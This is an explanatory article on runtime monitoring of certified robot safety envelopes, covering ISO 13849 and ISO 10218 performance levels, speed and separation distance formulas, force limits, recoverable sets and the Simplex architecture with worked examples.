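# Runtime monitoring of certified safety envelopes for robots

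## What is a certified safety envelope, and how can a robot leave it?

A safety envelope is the set of limits within which somebody assessed a robot as safe, together with the conditions that the assessment assumed. The limits cover quantities such as speed, contact force and distance to people. The conditions cover the robot's own health and its surroundings, such as working brakes, accurate sensors and a floor like the one in the test hall. Runtime monitoring checks both while the robot works, using components called runtime monitors that raise an alarm when a stated condition no longer holds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes runtime monitoring as well established wherever engineers can measure a system's state and write down its hazards. Monitoring is much harder when the robot relies on a neural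 network to perceive its surroundings.

One example is a warehouse mobile manipulator, a wheeled base with a robot arm that drives along the aisles and moves boxes from shelves into bins. A learned controller called a vision-language-action (VLA) policy chooses its movements based on camera images and a verbal instruction. The robot's envelope might read as follows (the figures are illustrative and don't describe a real product):

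| Part of the envelope | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Base speed | at most 1.2 m/s |
| Contact force of the arm | at most 130 N |
| Workspace | aisles 1 to 6, gripper never above 1.8 m |
| Distance to people | base brakes when a person is nearer than 1.0 m |
| Payload | at most 5 kg |
| Floor | dry, level concrete |
| Lighting | 200 to 1,000 lux |
| Brakes | slow the loaded base by at least 1.5 m/s every second |

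The robot can compare its speed, force, position and distance limits with sensor readings at any moment. The conditions of the floor and the brakes are assumptions, at least on a robot with no sensor for them. Payload is a limit the robot can check if the arm has force sensors to weigh the box, but an assumption if the arm relies on a weight that an engineer entered at installation.

Designers of ordinary machines start in much the same way. In its guide to ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, the German Social Accident Insurance's occupational safety institute (IFA, 2017) says that risk reduction starts from a machine's space, time and use limits. The use limits have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including people who defeat the safeguards.

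### What the certificate covers

"Certified" here means, loosely, that an independent body or the manufacturer, depending on the product and the law, has assessed particular safety functions under stated conditions of use. A safety function is a function of the control system whose failure could increase the risk to people, such as a protective stop. The designer must specify each one in detail. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary of changes to the standard by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists what the specification must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the maximum time from trigger to safe state, the operating modes in which the function is active, the machine's behaviour when power fails, and the required reliability. For the warehouse robot, a specification might require the base to come to a standstill within one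 second when a person comes nearer than 1.0 m in automatic mode.

Such an assessment may cover only part of a robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, treats the arm as an incomplete machine. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because an engineer can validate only an application as collaborative, not an arm by itself. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the application and the cell around it. Both parts exclude the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so a warehouse robot can carry an arm that meets ISO 10218 even though nobody has assessed the robot's driving.

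A separate American standard, R15.08, addresses that gap. According to the International Federation of Robotics article *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, neither the older vehicle standards nor the arm standards fully covered the current state of robot mobility. The third part of R15.08, which ANSI, the American standards institute, dates to 2026, sets out what users must do to operate robots safely in their specific environment. Giving users this responsibility seems right when the envelope includes a dry floor, since only the warehouse operator can keep it dry.

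Certifying a robot arm does not certify the learned policy that drives it. IFA divides a machine's control system into safety-related parts and a usually much larger remainder that performs normal operation, and the policy belongs to the remainder. DGUV points out that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. *VLPSA* (2026) notes that learned policies provide no formal safety guarantees and proposes a collision-avoidance layer for them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, concludes that in industry VLA models cannot run as unconstrained controllers and must work with certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops.

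This arrangement prevents many hazards, but not all, because the certified layer caps speed and force whatever the policy commands. A policy can still leave a 5 kg box half over the edge of a shelf, above a walkway, without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that a stable controller can carry out an unsafe objective.

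### Performance levels

ISO 13849 grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below come from IFA, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years of non-stop running per failure |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 |
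| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The performance level (PL) that a safety function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. ISO sets this level for industrial arms. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, gives PL d for Class II robots and PL b for Class I. ISO prescribes a test of the manipulator's maximum force for Class I.

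The rate of dangerous failures allowed at PL d is low for one robot but adds up across a fleet. A thousand robots that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate five million hours, which at PL d means between 0.5 and 5 dangerous failures a year for each safety function. After such a failure, the protective stop would not work, which could lead to an accident if somebody stepped in front of the robot before a self-test or a technician found the defect.

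The hourly figure also omits systematic failures. A product used in the wrong environment can fail systematically, and IFA warns that even the most favourable failure probabilities are then of no benefit. The standard therefore also requires qualitative measures against systematic failure. Learned perception makes the omission larger, because the hourly figure does not count cases where a network overlooks a person while running on faultless hardware.

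### Crossed limits and failed assumptions

A robot can leave its envelope by crossing a measured limit. For example, the warehouse base rolls down a loading ramp with a full load, and its measured speed climbs to 1.4 m/s, above the limit of 1.2 m/s. A simple comparison of the speed reading with the limit catches the breach.

It can also leave the envelope while every reading stays normal, because an assumption behind a limit has stopped being true. The 1.0 m limit on distance to people depends on how far the base travels before it stands still. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, that distance is

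*d = v·t + v² / (2a)*.

At 1.2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and unworn brakes that decelerate it at 1.5 m/s², the base needs 0.24 + 0.48 = 0.72 m to stop, so it halts 28 cm short of a person standing still 1 m away. If wear halves the deceleration to 0.75 m/s², the base needs 0.24 + 0.96 = 1.20 m and hits the person. Until the base brakes, its speed and payload are within bounds and the scanner measures the distance correctly.

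IFA's worked example of a paper-cutting guillotine deals with this kind of decay. Over a service life of about 20 years, wear may lengthen the time a movement takes to stop, so the machine must detect an excessive overrun and shut down. The machine therefore checks a limit that the designer would otherwise have to assume still holds. Robot builders can often do the same, but they must then assume that each added sensor works.

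Sometimes a robot exceeds a limit undetected because a measurement is wrong. Suppose the robot computes its speed from wheel rotation and a wheel radius of 100 mm, but a technician fits wheels with a radius of 110 mm. When the controller reports 1.20 m/s, the base is moving at 1.32 m/s. The assumption about wheel radius no longer holds, so the controller doesn't detect that the base has exceeded its speed limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor drift, stale state estimates, communication delay, degraded actuators and insufficient braking as other causes with a similar effect.

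An assumption can also fail long before it causes an accident. A robot base with only half its braking power may work for weeks if nobody steps in front of it, so a clean accident record is weak evidence that the envelope's assumptions still hold.

### Faults, failures and unfamiliar images

Engineers use several overlapping terms for problems, including fault and failure. A fault is a defect in a component, and a failure is the loss of the service that the component or robot should deliver. A scratch on the lens of the warehouse robot's camera is a fault. It leads to a failure when it hides the edge of a box and the gripper misses the box, but a scratch at the rim of the picture may never do so.

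An anomaly is an observation that departs from a model of normal operation, whether or not it is dangerous. Balloons from a staff party drifting through the camera's view are an anomaly but probably not a failure. A fault can also occur without any single image looking anomalous, as when a camera freezes and keeps sending its last image of an empty aisle.

Three further terms concern the inputs to a learned model. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of operating conditions, such as lighting, floor, weather or area, for which engineers designed the system. The idea comes from automated driving, and the European aviation regulator EASA has since adapted it to machine-learning components. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the model's training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one for which the model in use gives an unacceptable output, whether or not the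 input is unusual. The following images show how the three differ.

| Camera image | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model correct? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark aisle at 20 lux, a condition the training images happened to include; box located correctly | no | yes | yes | ODD violation |
| Box in orange film that no training image showed; located correctly | yes | no | yes | OOD, within model scope |
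| Ordinary brown box in ordinary light; edge placed 4 cm too far left | yes | yes | no | OMS, in-distribution |
| Box behind strapping of a new kind; not detected | yes | no | no | OOD and OMS |

Dario and colleagues use these distinctions to classify monitors. They draw the training distribution inside the ODD, because developers are supposed to collect data that represent the ODD, and they draw the model's scope partly overlapping the training distribution. This separates three threats: inputs outside the ODD, inputs inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, and inputs inside the training distribution on which the model still errs. Placing the training distribution entirely inside the ODD is a choice made for clarity. In their example of runway images, only about 64% of the training set lay inside the ODD.

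Each threat has its own kind of monitor. An ODD monitor checks whether written rules are met, often using extra sensors such as a light meter, and is the easiest kind to verify. An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data and does not consider how the model processes that input. An OMS monitor examines the model's internal activations or its output for signs of error.

Many papers use "OOD" more loosely. Dario and colleagues observe that most methods labelled OOD use the model's internal features or its confidence, and reclassify them as OMS monitors. This matters in practice because an engineer cannot tell from an alarm that depends on both the image and the model's processing of it which of the two was at fault. A detector that spots orange film well may also be poor at spotting the misplaced edge.

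Checks on operating conditions and on familiarity are still useful alongside OMS monitoring, even though errors are what cause harm. Nobody can specify the boundary of a model's scope in advance, because that would require the right answer for every possible image, and a robot that had those answers would not need the model. OMS monitors therefore rely on symptoms of error.

### The monitoring loop

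A runtime monitor repeatedly checks whether a signal still satisfies the stated condition and triggers a response if it does not. A brake monitor on the warehouse robot could record the deceleration at every routine stop and compare it with the 1.5 m/s² in the envelope. If it measured only 0.75 m/s², it could cap the base's speed at 0.9 m/s, which would keep the stopping distance at the original 0.72 m according to the formula above. An assessor might not accept a robot that keeps working on half-strength brakes, and the more usual fallback (the simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over after an alarm) is to stop.

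Stopping is not always safe. Gravity can pull down an arm that is holding a box overhead, which is why IFA calls for additional mechanical brakes on vertical axes. Legged robots are harder to stop safely. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power, so the classic safe state is itself a hazard. They connected a humanoid to a certified external safety chain with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller. They could quantify the chain's reliability with established methods, but they could not certify the robot's own reaction to the stop signal.

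The decision step can raise an alarm while the monitored condition still holds (a false alarm) or raise no alarm although the condition has failed (a missed detection). A late alarm can be as bad as a missed one because, at 1.2 m/s, a further delay of a quarter of a second uses up the whole 28 cm margin in front of the person.

Whether an alarm is false depends on the condition the monitor checks. An alarm at the orange film is correct for an OOD monitor, because the image is unfamiliar, but false for an OMS monitor, because the model located the box. In both cases, people in the aisle see a robot stop for no apparent reason. If that happens often enough, somebody will want to switch the monitor off. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise any motive for defeating a safety function.

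## How do certified robots check speed, position, force and distance to people?

Industrial robot arms usually have built-in runtime monitors. One controller plans and carries out movements, while a separate safety controller compares speed, position and force with limits an engineer has entered. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, which covers the company's own arms, includes the following checks and tolerances.

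| Monitored quantity | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Speed of each joint | 1.15° per second |
| Speed of the tool and the elbow | 50 mm/s |
| Position and tilt of the tool | 40 mm and 3° |
| Force at the tool and the elbow | 25 N |
| Momentum of the arm | 3 kg·m/s |
| Time needed to stop | 50 ms |
| Distance needed to stop | 40 mm |

The speed check covers only the tool and the elbow, which is enough because no point between them can move faster than both. Because of the tolerances, an engineer who has to keep the tool below 250 mm/s would be prudent to set the limit at 200 mm/s.

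Two of the checks concern the arm's braking. The safety controller continually checks whether the arm could still stop within set limits on stopping time and distance, and slows it down if not. The warehouse robot's stopping distance, by contrast, was an unchecked assumption. Universal Robots tells users who set these two limits that they don't need to verify stopping performance periodically, though that is the manufacturer's own advice.

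The arm can stop in three ways. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop brakes the arm under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brakes it the same way but leaves the power on. On these arms the emergency stop is category 1. The protective stop, which a light curtain can trigger when a person breaks its beam, is category 2. After a protective stop, the arm holds its position under power while the safety controller checks that it stays still (a monitored standstill). If the arm exceeds a limit or the safety controller detects a fault in itself, the motors lose power.

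### From two encoders to the motor power

A single faulty sensor could make a speed check fail, so safety controllers commonly process each measurement twice. As a simplified example that doesn't describe a particular product, suppose the tool sits 0.8 m from a turning joint and may move at no more than 250 mm/s. One encoder, a rotation sensor, is on the motor, and a second is on the joint itself, beyond the gearbox.

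1. Each encoder sends its reading to its own processor. Processor A divides the motor's rotation by the gear ratio, while processor B reads the joint directly.
2. Each processor multiplies the joint speed by 0.8 m. At 0.30 radians per second, both arrive at 240 mm/s.
3. Each compares its result with the limit, and then with the other processor's result.
4. If a result exceeds the limit, or the two results differ by more than a set tolerance, the processor opens a switch in the motors' power supply. Each processor has its own switch, and the two switches sit in series, so either one can cut the power. Spring-loaded brakes then clamp the joints.

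Suppose the motor encoder sticks and reports zero while the joint turns at 0.20 radians per second. The tool moves at a harmless 160 mm/s, but the processors' speed values differ by 160 mm/s, so the arm stops. The second channel therefore allows the fault to be detected before a dangerous speed can go unnoticed.

Two channels don't help detect an error they share. If a technician fits a longer tool, with its tip 1.0 m from the joint, but leaves the distance set to 0.8 m, both processors calculate 240 mm/s when the tip is moving at 300 mm/s. Their results match, so the arm keeps moving.

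Hardware reliability also depends on the other devices in the safety chain. Universal Robots rates each of its safety functions below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, near the better end of PL d. But a protective stop also needs a sensor to detect the person, and the devices' failure rates add up. If a light curtain and an external safety controller each contributed 2 × 10⁻⁷ (invented figures), the complete function would have a rate of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is still within PL d but about three times the rate of the arm alone.

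### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required all safety functions to meet PL d and have a category 3 structure, in which no single fault may disable the function. Part 2 of the more specific 2025 edition lists almost every conceivable safety function and gives each a default level, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee.

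| Safety function | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | hazardous movements covered by the protective device cease | PL d |
| Emergency stop | all hazardous machine functions cease | PL c |
| Reduced speed | speed stays at or below a set value of at most 250 mm/s | PL d |
| Enabling function | protective stop, for instance when somebody lets go of the enabling switch | PL d |

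The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four, probably because it only works if somebody presses the button and so can't be the main protection. For that reason, Universal Robots warns customers not to use it for safeguarding.

A designer can adopt the default level or justify a different one with a more extensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex with this list as informative, but ISO's published contents list marks it as normative, which means binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. Part 1, which covers the arm alone, has its own clauses on speed monitoring, monitored standstill, software limits on movement, and limits on stopping time and distance. Its method for measuring stopping time and distance is also binding.

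Part 1 sorts arms into two classes, and *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) analyses the consequences, based on the final draft. A Class I arm has at most 10 kg of moving parts, and its construction limits its speed to 250 mm/s and its force to 50 N. All other arms are Class II, including those that need a safety function to stay within these limits. Class I safety functions must reach PL b, which a manufacturer can achieve with a single unmonitored channel.

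This makes small arms cheaper to build but may make them harder to integrate. For example, Ferraro and colleagues describe a protective stop that combines the arm's own stop at PL b with a gripper's stop at PL c. If the individual failure rates are unknown, the combination can reach PL b at most, even when the task needs PL c or PL d. The integrator then has to improve the arm's stop or add an external safety function.

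Class II arms no longer have to combine PL d with category 3. A failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is now an alternative. A product manager at the automation company KEBA, interviewed before the final text of the standard appeared, wondered whether single-channel safety systems would follow in robotics (*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, 2024). The doubled encoders described above are therefore common but not the only way to meet the standard.

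The new requirements include explaining how an arm's speed limit can also cover the movement of its base, for example along a rail. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* calls this feasible but a "head scratcher" for manufacturers. If the tool moves at 0.25 m/s relative to the base while the base travels at 0.5 m/s in the same direction, the tool moves at 0.75 m/s relative to a bystander.

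The EU published references to the standards in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. Since then, a manufacturer who follows the standards is presumed to conform to the Machinery Directive requirements they cover.

### How far away must a person be?

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* calls it the first comprehensive framework for such work, and most of its content is now in ISO 10218-2. One of its methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops early enough that it never touches a person while moving. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that factories usually implement this method by surrounding the arm with a light curtain. A laser scanner or camera can instead measure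 the distance to people continuously.

The required distance extends the stopping-distance formula for the warehouse base by letting the person walk too. Suppose a person heads for the arm at speed *v*ₕ while the arm moves towards the person at speed *v*ᵣ. For the reaction time *T*ᵣ the arm carries on as before, and then it brakes for the stopping time *T*ₛ. The person keeps walking throughout. This gives three distances:

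- the person's travel, *S*ₕ = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ)
- the robot's travel before it brakes, *S*ᵣ = *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ
- the robot's stopping distance, *S*ₛ = *v*ᵣ*T*ₛ/2, if it brakes at constant deceleration and so averages half its initial speed.

Three allowances come on top. *C* is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. *Z*_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position and *Z*ᵣ the uncertainty in the robot's. The protective separation distance, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it from ISO/TS 15066, is the sum:

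*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ.

The usual value for an approaching person is 1.6 m/s, a walking speed from the standard ISO 13855. With a reaction time of 0.1 s and 0.2 m for the three allowances together, an arm that brakes at 3.3 m/s² needs these distances:

| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s, stops in 0.3 s | Robot at 0.5 m/s, stops in 0.15 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
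| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m | 0.5 × 0.15 / 2 = 0.04 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **0.69 m** |

Most of the distance comes from the person's walking, so halving the robot's speed shortens the distance by only 40 cm. Even a robot that barely moves would need 36 cm. Every additional 0.1 s before braking adds 26 cm at the higher speed.

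The reaction time must include the whole delay between the person's arrival and the start of braking. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) includes the time to collect sensor data, process them on a remote computer and activate the stop. Switching to stricter limits also takes time. Universal Robots allows its arms up to 500 ms to reach their reduced settings after an external signal, and a walking person covers 0.8 m in that time.

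This formula can easily give an unrealistically short distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, gives an example for a UR10e arm with a speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. The result is 0.236 m before any allowance for the sensor. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 ms travels 250 mm. The survey presents the figures as configurable safety parameters, and the arm could probably meet all of them only by slowing down. If it braked evenly, it could stop in 100 ms over 50 mm only from a speed of 1 m/s.

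### Separation monitoring in experiments

Published experiments mostly use the same equation with different numbers. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) used speeds of 1.6 m/s for the person and 0.5 m/s for a small UR3 arm, and a stopping time of 400 ms from the arm's manual. This gives a distance of about 0.8 m, somewhat more than in the second column above because the arm takes longer to stop.

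*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed that a person approaches at only 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. With the paper's other values and constant braking, the minimum distance is 0.35 m, compared with 0.53 m at the standard walking speed. The study also recorded how long the arm spent closer to the person than the formula allows. This is useful because a monitor that computes the right distance may still fail to maintain it. The perception system ran at only 10 Hz, so a hand moving at 0.8 m/s could travel 8 cm between readings.

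A fast calculation is of limited use if the arm brakes slowly. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the calculation took a measured 5 ms, but the experimenters had capped each joint's deceleration at 1.5 radians per second squared. At that limit, a joint turning at 1 radian per second needs 0.67 s to stop, and a walking person covers more than a metre in that time.

Cameras with neural networks introduce errors of position and recognition. Wang, Wang and colleagues mounted a camera above a robot cell and trained a network to draw rectangles around the person and the robot (*Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance from the University of York's assurance programme). Repeated calibrations of the camera had a spread of 5 cm, so they enlarged the rectangles by up to 15 cm. Two of their other choices seem less cautious. They discarded any detection with less than 80% confidence, which could remove a real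 person from a video frame, although the network may detect the person again in the next frame. They also classed a situation as safe until the rectangles overlapped, whereas the formula above would require about a metre between person and robot. They say that the approach is not certified for industrial use and must not be the only safety system.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) is the only field test among these experiments. It added cameras to two working production cells where laser scanners already stopped the robot, and the cameras played no part in the safety function. A large protective field lets the robot move fast, but it also stops the robot for people who are merely walking past. A small field causes fewer stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. The cameras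 recorded where people went over several shifts, and software replayed their paths against different field sizes to find the size that lost the least time.

In one of the two test cells, the software proposed reducing the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity across both cells rose by 9% on average over the test period, but this gain is hard to generalise because the sample is small and confidentiality agreements kept the underlying data private. The design is more convincing, because a safety engineer reviews each proposal before anybody changes the scanner. A camera error can therefore produce a poor suggestion but cannot disable the stop. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues found no other companies willing to take part, and the two that did were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test.

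The formula's assumption that a person walks at constant speed also causes needless stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, instead use the person's measured acceleration to predict the closest approach.

### When contact is allowed

A person and a robot arm can't stay a metre apart when they assemble the same part. Power and force limiting instead permits contact but keeps it below the threshold of injury. IBF Solutions distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the person can't move away. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move away.

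ISO 10218-2 gives limits for both force and pressure, because the same force can be harmless or painful depending on the area over which it acts. A force of 130 N produces 13 N/cm² on a padded surface of 10 cm², but 260 N/cm² on an edge of 0.5 cm². Force limits therefore matter most for broad contact with the arm itself, and pressure limits for contact with the edges of tools and workpieces.

The 50 N limit for Class I arms is based on pain research. At the University of Mainz, researchers pressed a flat 1.4 cm² metal surface with rounded edges against volunteers' bodies to find the force and pressure at which pain begins. Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 N is below the onset of pain for every body area in that study, and so is the pressure of 100 N/cm² that results when 50 N acts on the 0.5 cm² contact area in the draft's force test. They asked for clarification because the draft elsewhere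 specified a minimum area of 1 cm² for the same measurement, which would halve the pressure.

To check a finished application, an integrator typically has the arm strike or clamp a measuring instrument placed where a person's hand or shoulder might be. The instrument contains a force sensor behind a spring and padding that imitate soft tissue, and a film or sensor sheet records the pressure. The annex of ISO's Part 2 on validating such applications is informative, as is the annex with the limit values, but the annex on separation distance is binding.

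The built-in force check is useful mainly when a robot clamps a person. Universal Robots' safety controller continually calculates how much torque each joint may exert without the force at the tool and elbow exceeding the limit. In a quick blow, the force may peak before any controller can react, so the limits on speed and momentum matter more. A moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter.

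### Newer certified sensors

Accuracy alone does not qualify a sensor for use in a safety function. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* explains that a proximity sensor on an industrial robot arm must meet the robot standards and reach a performance level under ISO 13849. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that a device's operating principle often rules it out for safety functions, though progress can change this within a few years.

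*Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports the certification of a sensor that uses sound to locate objects in three dimensions. Laser scanners like those in Bajrami's two cells sweep a horizontal plane and can miss an arm that reaches in above it. A sensor that covers a volume could reduce the part of the intrusion allowance that accounts for such reaches. Sound is slower than light, but an echo from 3 m away still returns in about 17 ms.

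Another approach builds the sensing into the arm. In the press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), Mantis Robotics claims that its arm is the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with a safety certificate. The company says that the arm detects objects within its operating range, adjusts its speed to them, and has 47 safety functions at PL d. The Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS issued the certificate. The release omits the detection range and reaction time, which a user would need for the separation formula. At the stated top speed of 10 m/s, the tool would travel half a metre if the reaction time were 0.05 s, so the arm presumably moves much more slowly near people. The certificate covers only the arm, not the application around it.

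### What limit checks miss

All these checks depend on settings that someone has entered, such as the payload. Many arms estimate contact force from the torque in their joints, after subtracting the torque needed to carry the load. If the payload is set to 1 kg but the gripper holds 3 kg, the arm presses down on a trapped hand with almost 20 N more than it calculates. That error is smaller than the 25 N tolerance of the force check in the table above, so the safety controller might never detect it. A heavier load can also lengthen the stopping distance. ISO 10218 has clauses on the payload setting and on verifying the parameters of safety functions, but the verification is valid only until someone changes the gripper or the product.

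A force limit also doesn't account for the tool's shape. A blade pressed against skin with 50 N, touching along 10 mm with an edge 0.1 mm wide, exerts 5,000 N/cm², fifty times the pressure in the Class I test. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* deals with such a tool by confining the arm to a region above the cutting board and adding contact detection. The confinement matters more, because contact detection helps only after the knife has touched somebody.

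The task itself can also be dangerous, as with the box left half over the edge of a shelf. In the introduction to Part 2, ISO contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. An arm could place the hot bolt in somebody's palm at 200 mm/s and 5 N without exceeding any limit.

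## How can a monitor act before a limit is crossed?

A speed limit can be set with some slack, so that a small overshoot does no harm. The edge of a loading dock has no slack, so if an alarm sounds only when a robot reaches the edge, the robot's momentum carries it over.

Suppose a delivery robot drives towards such an edge at *v* = 2 m/s. Its brakes take hold *τ* = 0.2 s after an alarm and then slow it by *a* = 2 m/s². The stopping-distance formula used for the warehouse robot then gives

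*v·τ + v²/(2a)* = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 m.

On a wet floor that limits braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 m to stop. A monitor that still uses the dry-floor value raises the alarm 1 m too late, and the robot goes over the edge at 1.4 m/s.

The monitor's own sampling period adds to the distance. With ten checks per second, the robot may pass the 1.4 m mark just after one check and travel another 0.2 m before the next, so the alarm has to come at 1.6 m. Even that assumes a constant speed. If the robot's controller accelerates at 1 m/s² until the brakes take hold, the robot covers 0.65 m, reaches 2.3 m/s and needs another 1.32 m to stop, which makes 1.97 m in total. (The separation-distance formula for people also adds the distance that the person walks.)

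### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the robot inside its limits. A state is everything that determines how the robot will move next, such as its position and speed. If we ignore reaction time, the delivery robot can recover as long as its distance *d* from the edge is at least *v²/(2a)*. On a dry floor, the highest recoverable speed is 2 m/s at 1 m from the edge and 1 m/s at 25 cm.

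Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't broken any limit yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. They use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set of states from which some action can still keep a system within its limits. The recoverable set of a particular fallback is often smaller. A robot 80 cm from the edge might avoid crossing it by swerving, but that doesn't help if its fallback only brakes in a straight line.

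Auto GCAS prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground by predicting the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and taking over when that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

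### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines a controller that nobody has verified with one that engineers trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the testing of new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three components:

- an advanced controller, such as a learned policy, which performs well but has no safety guarantee
- a trusted controller, which is simpler and usually slower
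- switching logic, which decides which of the two controls the robot.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats Simplex as a complement to testing and verification before deployment, because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework around this architecture and tried it on a surveillance drone. The switching logic runs once in every interval Δ:

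1. It reads the drone's current state.
2. If the advanced controller is flying, it works out every state the drone could reach within 2Δ, whatever commands it receives. If any of them lies outside the region in which the trusted controller can keep the drone safe, the trusted controller takes over.
3. If the trusted controller is flying, it checks whether the drone has returned to a smaller inner region, from which no command could cause a breach within 2Δ. If so, the advanced controller gets control back.

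The logic checks for danger two intervals (2Δ) ahead because a danger that arises just after a check can go unnoticed for up to Δ, and the trusted controller may take up to another Δ to issue its first command. The only thing engineers have to prove about the advanced controller is which commands it can give.

The same logic applies to the battery. The drone starts landing when its charge, minus the most it could use within 2Δ, is less than it needs to land from its maximum height. In a made-up example where that landing takes 12% of the battery and the drone can use at most 3% within 2Δ, it has to start landing when the charge falls below 15%.

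With the advanced controller alone, the drone took 10 seconds to fly a course between four waypoints but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the trusted controller alone and 14 with the two combined. Desai and colleagues also simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 km. In 109 cases, the trusted controller took control and averted a potential failure. The advanced controller flew the drone more than 96% of the time.

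The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Each time, the switching logic had correctly switched to the trusted controller, but the computer didn't run that controller in time. The safety proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, which an ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would avoid these crashes, but they left that for future work. The simulated city was also easy, with no wind and only stationary obstacles whose positions the software had in advance. The team flew the software on a real drone too, but the crash and takeover counts come from simulation.

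### Computing reachable sets

Step 2 above needs a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in after a given time. Suppose the delivery robot's speed is between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, its position is uncertain by 5 cm, and the floor allows a deceleration between 1 and 2 m/s². If it brakes now, it will stop between 1.23 m and 2.68 m ahead. A monitor that covers every case has to brake 2.68 m before the edge, over a metre earlier than it would need to on a dry floor.

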